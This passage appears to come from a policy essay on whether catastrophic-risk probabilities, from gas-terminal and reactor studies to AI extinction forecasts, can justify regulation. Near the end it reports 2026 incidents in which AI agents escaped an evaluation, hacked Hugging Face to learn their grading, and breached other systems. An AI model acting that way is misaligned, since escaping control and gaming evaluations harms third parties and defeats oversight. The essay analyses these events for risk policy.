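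Mandl and Lathrop (1983), in *Liquefied Energy Gas Terminal Risk*, found something similar at Point Conception, a remote site further up the coast. Three studies' estimates of the probability of a spill from a ship accident differed by a factor of around 10,000. None of the three was the most cautious throughout. The study with the highest spill probability made less cautious assumptions elsewhere, so the estimates of expected deaths were closer together.

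Some of the disagreement concerned things nobody had measured, such as the chance that a drifting cloud would catch fire. Several teams treated each house or person in the cloud as a possible source of ignition. With 35 sources, the cloud has a 30% chance of igniting if each source has a 1% chance of setting it off, and a 97% chance if each has a 10% chance. The teams used values across roughly that range.

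The ship-accident models were also less independent of past data than they looked. According to Margulies, analysts typically had to multiply a model's result by roughly 1 in 10,000 to match historical accidents. After a correction that large, the overall level of the estimate comes from the accident records, and the model mainly adapts it to a particular harbour.

Mandl and Lathrop concluded that "the predilections of the analyst" could affect the result more than the site or the technology did. They thought an uncertainty range of at least a factor of 100 was defensible for most of these estimates, even where the analysts had reported none. They wanted analysts to use data where possible, identify any probability that came from judgment, and ask several experts to estimate it. They also proposed combining the rival studies into one, which would have produced a wider range than any single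 study had.

### What a few accidents can settle

Even one or two accidents can discredit a very low estimate. Raju mentions that Boeing expected the lithium-ion batteries on its 787 airliner to vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but that they did so twice in the first 52,000. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the odds against two such events in that time would have been more than 70,000 to 1.

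Choosing between two estimates that are both fairly low is much harder. Suppose a country runs 100 reactors for 40 years without a meltdown. The chance of this is 67% if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and 88% if it is 1 in 30,000, so the record favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1. A single meltdown would favour the higher rate by 2.3 to 1, which isn't decisive either. To favour the lower rate by 20 to 1, the country would need about 45,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. That would take 100 reactors 450 years, and none of the original ones would still be running by then.

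Politicians sometimes read more into a clean record than it supports. In 2011 India's prime minister called the safety record of the country's reactors over 335 reactor-years "impeccable". Raju later put the total at 394. Even if Indian reactors averaged one accident per 1,000 reactor-years, which would be worse than the world average by most counts, there would be a 67% chance of no accidents in 394 reactor-years. A clean record at a single gas terminal is even weaker evidence, because thirty years without a spill would show with 95% confidence only that spills happen less than about once in ten years.

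### Is the total beside the point?

Some engineers defend risk assessment without defending its final number. Raju quotes a defence that concedes the results don't represent the true risks but calls the method a useful "platform for technical exchanges" between regulators and industry. Mandl and Lathrop (1981), in *Assessment and Comparison of Liquefied Energy Gas Terminal Risk*, thought the terminal studies, whatever their flaws, were "clearly superior" to less systematic ways of finding a system's weaknesses. Even Wheatley and his co-authors offer their accident statistics to complement the industry's assessments, according to the University of Sussex.

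There is a good case for this, and the 1978 reviewers of the reactor study also trusted comparisons between accident sequences more than the total. But the ranking of weak points comes from the same model as the total and can be wrong for the same reasons. Raju gives the example of Fukushima's 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, exactly 12 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years. The tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. A ranking that assumed independent failures would have put the loss of the generators near the bottom of the list of things to fix.

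The defence also doesn't cover all the ways regulators use these numbers. The NRC's goal for calculated core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and India's guidelines for new plants suggest 1 in 100,000. Checking a plant against either target requires calculating the total, so the total's accuracy matters.

Analysts don't always look for the weak points. Only two of the 13 studies of gas terminals and shipping in Mandl and Lathrop's 1983 comparison identified the single event that posed the highest risk. In one, it was a tanker running aground, and in the other, it was a transfer pipeline bursting and the gas igniting after a delay.

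## Is the typology a history of risk practice or a new standard of proof?

The totals that regulators compare with their reactor targets combine frequency, model and judgment estimates. If Narayanan and Kapoor's typology is a history of risk practice, these totals are evidence against it. If it is a standard of proof, the totals may not meet it.

### The case for reading it as history

The best defence of the descriptive reading is that Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, wrote only that "most" risk estimates are inductive. That is probably true if each estimate counts equally, because car insurers calculate enormous numbers of premiums, largely from counts of claims, while estimates of meltdown rates and hurricane losses come from far fewer calculations.

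They also presented the three categories as ways to convince a sceptic. They never said that a number must rest on only one, and their asteroid example uses two. On this reading, a fault tree is compatible with the typology, because an engineer can defend the pump's failure rate with test records and the structure of the tree with logic.

This defence works, but the history then adds little to the argument. The estimates that governments use for meltdowns, hurricanes and rising seas are nearly all blended. If a blended estimate can convince a sceptic step by step, finding some judgment in an AI forecast doesn't disqualify it. The critic has to show that the forecast relies too heavily on judgment.

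The wording changed in 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that "grounded" probability estimates are either inductive or deductive, and that deductive ones need precise models, "as in poker". Poker allows a precise model because the player knows exactly which cards are in the deck, whereas no engineer has a list of all the ways a valve can stick. Taken literally, the 2025 version excludes fault trees, catastrophe models and climate models, because somebody had to estimate their inputs. Calling an estimate "grounded" also judges it, so this version is easier to read as a standard than as a history.

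### The argument from legitimacy

Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to justify them, because readers can ignore them. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should justify the estimates it acts on, because it has power over people who may disagree with it. They consider it a core principle of liberal democracy that the state should not restrict freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

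Suppose a minister bans the open release of powerful AI models because a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 3%. Companies and researchers who build on open models will ask where the 3% came from. The minister can only pass on the forecaster's explanation, and if that is only "trust my judgment", the minister has no reason to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor think the explanation matters more when a policy is expensive and its costs fall unevenly, as they would here.

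Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately put a heavier burden of proof on supporters of restrictions, who have to answer the suspicion that forecasts are too high. They give several grounds for this suspicion. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who said 0% for something that then happened, which encourages unsure forecasters to guess high. They leave aside the reasons why forecasts might be too low, because nobody is using low forecasts to justify restrictions.

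The argument applies to coercion, not to private decisions. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematicians who work on AI safety. If they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The 0.1% is a supposition, and with a reduction of one in a million the expected number would be about 8,000. But the institute recruits willing mathematicians and restricts nobody. Gowers says its founder expects that an international treaty to slow AI development would do far more for safety, but such a treaty would need the kind of justification that Narayanan and Kapoor want.

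This argument doesn't depend on what insurers or engineers did in the past. A state could owe its citizens an explanation even if every profession had always mixed frequency, model and judgment estimates. But history does affect how strict a standard of proof can reasonably be. If a policy needs a probability free of judgment, reactor targets and Florida's hurricane rates fail that standard along with AI forecasts.

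Tokson (2024), a law professor, similarly objects in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that the principle about reasonable rejection would invalidate a "massive swath" of existing laws if anyone took it seriously. Regulators have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate the risks or guess at them.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer by asking for an explanation instead of a pure estimate. A utility that dislikes a reactor calculation can dispute the failure rate of a particular valve, and the regulator can reply with test results. This standard is more workable, but publishing the reasons for an estimate isn't enough to meet it. They praise the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for publishing its forecasters' reasons at length, but still reject its extinction figures because they find the reasons speculative.

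### What they have written since 2024

*AI as Normal Technology* repeats the legitimacy argument and bases a policy on it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. They favour measures that help whether or not AI turns out to be extremely dangerous, such as early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. They reject limits on who can obtain powerful models, partly because such limits would leave a few companies as single points of failure.

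Critics have applied the reference class problem to Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument. Calling AI a normal technology means comparing it with earlier ones, and somebody has to judge that the comparison fits. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* disputes that judgment and offers the history of chess as a parallel for how Narayanan and Kapoor's argument may age. They can fairly say that they take qualitative lessons from the past and no probabilities, but a policy can depend as heavily on a qualitative comparison as on a number.

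*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, gives a more flexible account of when restrictions need special justification. An intervention is more extraordinary if it responds to harm that people anticipate but haven't yet seen, if it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the case for it must be. This account doesn't rule out precaution. The paper treats American export controls on AI chips as a modest intervention, for example, and argues much more strongly against a licensing system that would let officials decide which models a company may release.

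That essay makes the legitimacy argument without mentioning inductive, deductive or subjective probabilities. The history it covers is of government restrictions, such as the failed American attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s. This is good evidence that the argument does not need the typology.

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, then escaped their developers' control in a series of incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. They now call for companies to be liable for what their agents do, and say technical and policy interventions are urgently needed. They based this position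 on observed events, without estimating a probability of extinction.

### Replies from lawyers, forecasters and Bayesians

Instead of a precise probability, Tokson proposes using maximin, a rule under which policymakers choose the option with the best worst case. If the worst result of leaving AI alone is extinction and the worst result of regulating it is slower progress, they should regulate. To exclude far-fetched disasters, Tokson applies the rule only to catastrophes with a nontrivial chance of happening, but somebody must judge what counts as nontrivial. The rule also doesn't settle the choice if both options could end in catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction.

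The claim that restrictions would raise the risk is a weak point in the 2024 essay. A commenter on their blog, AI as Normal Technology, asked how they could be confident of this when nobody can estimate the risk. Requiring more proof from the side that favors restriction doesn't justify the claim, which goes beyond saying that this side has failed to make its case. In 2025 they were more careful, and wrote that the consequences of each policy are uncertain in both direction and size.

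Defenders of forecasting say that numbers are useful even when nobody can verify them. Numbers are more precise than phrases like "very unlikely", which could mean 10% to one official and 0.01% to another. They also let people check whether someone's beliefs are consistent. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted attack shutting down the American power grid at 1%. If the attack happens, the sceptic's estimate of extinction can rise to at most 1 in 10,000 without contradicting those numbers. A sceptic who would then think extinction far more likely than that should have started with a higher estimate.

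Forecasts can also track a changing situation. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded 13 days later. Anyone could check that forecast within weeks, which isn't possible for a forecast of extinction by 2100. The defence is therefore much stronger for forecasts of intermediate events. Narayanan and Kapoor already welcome some of these, such as forecasts of AI's economic effects.

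Bayesian critics go further and deny that there are three kinds of probability. For a Bayesian, a probability is always a degree of belief, and a table of claims or a fault tree is a reason for holding it. Another commenter on the blog wanted forecasters to build a model entirely from informed priors, state every assumption, and test which ones affect the answer most. The European Food Safety Authority takes a similar view and treats even a well-supported probability as an expert judgment.

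I think the Bayesians are right about the classification, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede most of this when they say that a subjective estimate needs an inductive or deductive basis. But people can agree that all probabilities are beliefs and still trust some much more than others.

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* proposes judging which estimates to trust by whether the world can correct them. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to estimate that about 36 in 100 children died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the records would have shown the mistake. Insurers lose money when they misprice a risk, but a forecaster who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 30% faces no penalty for being wrong.

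This test groups estimates differently from the typology. An actuary's opinion about next year's claims is a judgment, but the actuary can correct it against the actual claims within a year. A manufacturer's figure of one meltdown in 1.4 million reactor-years comes from a model, and it would take many lifetimes of operating records to confirm. If what matters is whether an estimate can be corrected, some model estimates deserve less trust than some judgments.

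### A chain of five guesses

The critics' best fallback argument is that engineers use judgment to fill limited gaps, which data can later correct, while an AI extinction estimate is almost entirely judgment. The chemical storage tank, with its calculated rate of one overflow in 500 years, illustrates the engineering case. If the only guess behind that rate is the 1 in 10 chance that the operator misses the alarm, and the true chance could be anywhere from 1 in 30 to 1 in 3, then the true rate is between one overflow in 1,500 years and one in 150. That range spans a factor of ten, and the company can narrow it by running alarm drills.

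Another commenter on AI as Normal Technology estimated about a 1% chance of an AI takeover by multiplying five probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The table keeps the commenter's central figures and adds an illustrative range for each. The last column shows the final probability when only that step changes.

| Step | Central guess | Range | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
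| Someone builds human-level AI | 95% | 80–99% | 0.8–1.0% |
| Powerful agents arrive before alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) is easy | 65% | 40–90% | 0.6–1.3% |
| Alignment fails in very powerful agents | 20% | 5–60% | 0.2–2.8% |
| Misaligned agents are able to take over | 50% | 20–80% | 0.4–1.5% |
| No well-aligned AI stops them | 15% | 5–50% | 0.3–3.1% |

No single step moves the answer by more than a factor of 12, but the chance of takeover is 0.016% with every step at its low end and 21% with every step at its high end, more than 1,300 times higher. If the five errors were independent, many would cancel out, and the plausible range would narrow to a factor of about 40. They probably aren't independent, because someone who finds stories about runaway machines natural will tend to give higher answers at every step than someone who distrusts them.

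A published example shows how unstable such chains can be. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* combines a forecaster's probabilities for 11 claims about AI. A year earlier, the same forecaster's figure was 3.38%. Some of the 11 probabilities had gone up, but the more basic change was in method, because the forecaster had previously marked the result down to allow for bias and now thought this had wrongly reduced it by more than a factor of ten. The two decimal places suggest more precision than the method can provide.

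Tokson argues that the steps in such a chain have historical precedents. Programs already beat people at chess and Go, an AI system that was supposed to sort data deleted it instead, and invasive species have driven native ones to extinction. These cases make each step easier to believe, but they don't supply a rate. To estimate a frequency from the data-sorting case, someone would have to say how many systems could have failed that way and why a future superintelligence belongs in the same class.

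So the fallback is largely right, although tests can't close some of the gaps that matter most for a meltdown, such as the chance of several parts failing together.

### How far apart are the forecasters?

The tournament brought AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, together for months and paid them to persuade one another. These were their estimates of AI extinction by 2100:

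| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few people changed their minds. A follow-up study compared a "concerned" group with a group of sceptics, and Lohn reports their estimates as 25% and 0.1% respectively. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics doubted. The sceptics also thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

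Later figures are no closer together. The Cosmos Institute puts the average among surveyed AI researchers at about 14%, while prominent individuals' estimates range from 0% to nearly 100%. In September 2026, a safety researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust surveys that average researchers' opinions, because respondents may be unusually worried and share the same bias.

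Wide disagreement between estimates does not by itself distinguish AI forecasting from engineering. Three studies of the gas terminal at Point Conception differed by a factor of around 10,000 on the probability of a spill, far more than the gap between the concerned group and the sceptics. The engineers could at least check their ship-accident models against harbour records, whereas it is unclear what anyone could check estimates of AI extinction against.

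### Can more data settle the dispute?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a forum post from 2026, argues that evidence can't bring people's estimates of such catastrophes together. Under Bayes' theorem, the odds between two theories change only if one of them predicted the evidence better than the other. Suppose that under one theory advanced AI will destroy humanity once it passes some threshold, and under another it never will. Both predict that nothing terrible happens before the threshold. Another year without a catastrophe before then doesn't change the odds, so a person who gave the first theory a 50% chance and a person who gave it 5% both keep their estimates.

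New events may not help either, because the two sides can read them in opposite ways. If a model discovers many security flaws, one side raises its estimate because it sees abilities advancing faster than control, while the other lowers its estimate because it expects the warning to spur regulators and make later systems safer.

The post goes too far in saying that even a thousand years of safe AI would not settle the matter. That is true only of theories that make no prediction about those years. A theory that implies a 2% chance of catastrophe each year gradually becomes less credible if none occurs. Someone who gave it a 50% chance of being true should lower that to about 45% after ten years without a catastrophe, and to about 27% after 50. Many people who worry about AI expect trouble within decades, so the coming decades will partly test their views, though perhaps too late to help a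 government that has to decide now.

Unlike the typology, the post sorts probabilities by whether evidence forces people to agree on them. An estimate that started as pure opinion could still pass this test if later observations brought everyone to roughly the same figure.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single probability hides too much. He imagines a die on which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so our belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two measures our ignorance. If we go only by the sides we have seen, the probability is 1/3.

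For AI, Lohn would ask an expert for three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is 1 − N, and probability is C/(C + N). An expert who says 25% might mean C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0, and would then be claiming full knowledge of the odds. The same 25% could come from C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. An expert who gives those numbers has almost no evidence either way and finds catastrophe 99.7% plausible.

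The concerned group and the sceptics could even have the same belief in catastrophe. If both set C at 0.0005, the sceptics get their 0.1% with N at 0.4995, and the concerned group gets its 25% with N at 0.0015. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much remains unknown. Nobody asked the groups what they meant, so Lohn doesn't claim they meant this.

The method's probability becomes very unstable when ignorance is high. In the earlier example, raising C from 0.001 to 0.003 doubles it from 25% to 50%. Combining experts' beliefs requires further choices. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's belief is ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives 4.2%. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can give strange and varied results,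 and that policymakers should be as sceptical of these numbers as of ordinary probabilities.

His proposal replaces one judgment with three, so it won't satisfy someone who objects to judgment, but it does address part of the legitimacy argument. A minister who knows that an expert's 25% rests on almost no evidence can say so in public, and can't present it as an accident rate. However, the same minister could quote the 99.7%, and Lohn expects that high plausibility figures may motivate more aggressive policies.

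### The 2026 incidents as near misses

AI researchers have begun to borrow from safety engineering. *Engineering a Safer World* describes an approach to loss of control that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the AI. Its author did this kind of modelling for the UK government's AI institute in 2024, and still finds loss of control hard to define and analyse.

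The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels instead of a probability. At level 0 nobody has seen signs of trouble, at level 1 signs appear only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The levels depend on observations, but somebody has to classify those observations, which can be hard, as the incidents of 2026 show.

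In the best-known incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. The agents were taking a test, which suggests level 1, but the company they attacked was real. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* adds an incident in May at RubyGems, a software repository, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

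Analysts could weight such incidents as nuclear engineers weight near misses. Suppose AI companies disclose 20 in a year, and analysts give each a 1 in 100,000 chance of growing into a permanent loss of control. The total is 1 in 5,000 a year. If the right figure for each is 1 in 100 million, the total is 1 in 5 million. Reactor engineers can test a backup pump, but nobody has failure records for most of the barriers between a hacked company and a global catastrophe. The weight on each incident is therefore almost entirely judgment, even though the count is real data.

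The count has problems too. LawAI warns that companies may not report similar incidents, because the European reporting duty has important limits. If they disclosed only one incident in five, both totals should be five times higher, though that error is small compared with the factor of 1,000 from the weights. Analysts would also need to know how many agents were running, and for how long, to predict what happens when companies run ten times as many. Hundreds of agents that escape through the same weakness provide much less information than hundreds of separate escapes, because they share one cause, as the three meltdowns at Fukushima did.

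Incident data could still give a frequency estimate for a narrower question, such as how often agents break out of their test environments. That rate could be one input to a longer chain of estimates, and a regulator could use it without taking a view on extinction.

People on each side have interpreted the incidents to fit what they already believed. Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support their view that dangerous behaviour will become visible before it can do serious harm, because the agents were bad at hiding what they had done. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, stress in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that agents were breaking loose in May and that OpenAI said little until the end of July. The evidence changed some minds, as Kapoor and Narayanan's admissions show, but more about computer security than about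 extinction.

The forum post on unprecedented catastrophes suggests that both sides agree in advance on an observable event and on what it would mean. One of its examples is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. Suppose the two sides agree that this has a 30% chance of happening within five years if the pessimists' theory is right, and a 3% chance if it is wrong. Seeing it happen would multiply the odds that the theory is right by ten, and five years without it would cut those odds by about a quarter.
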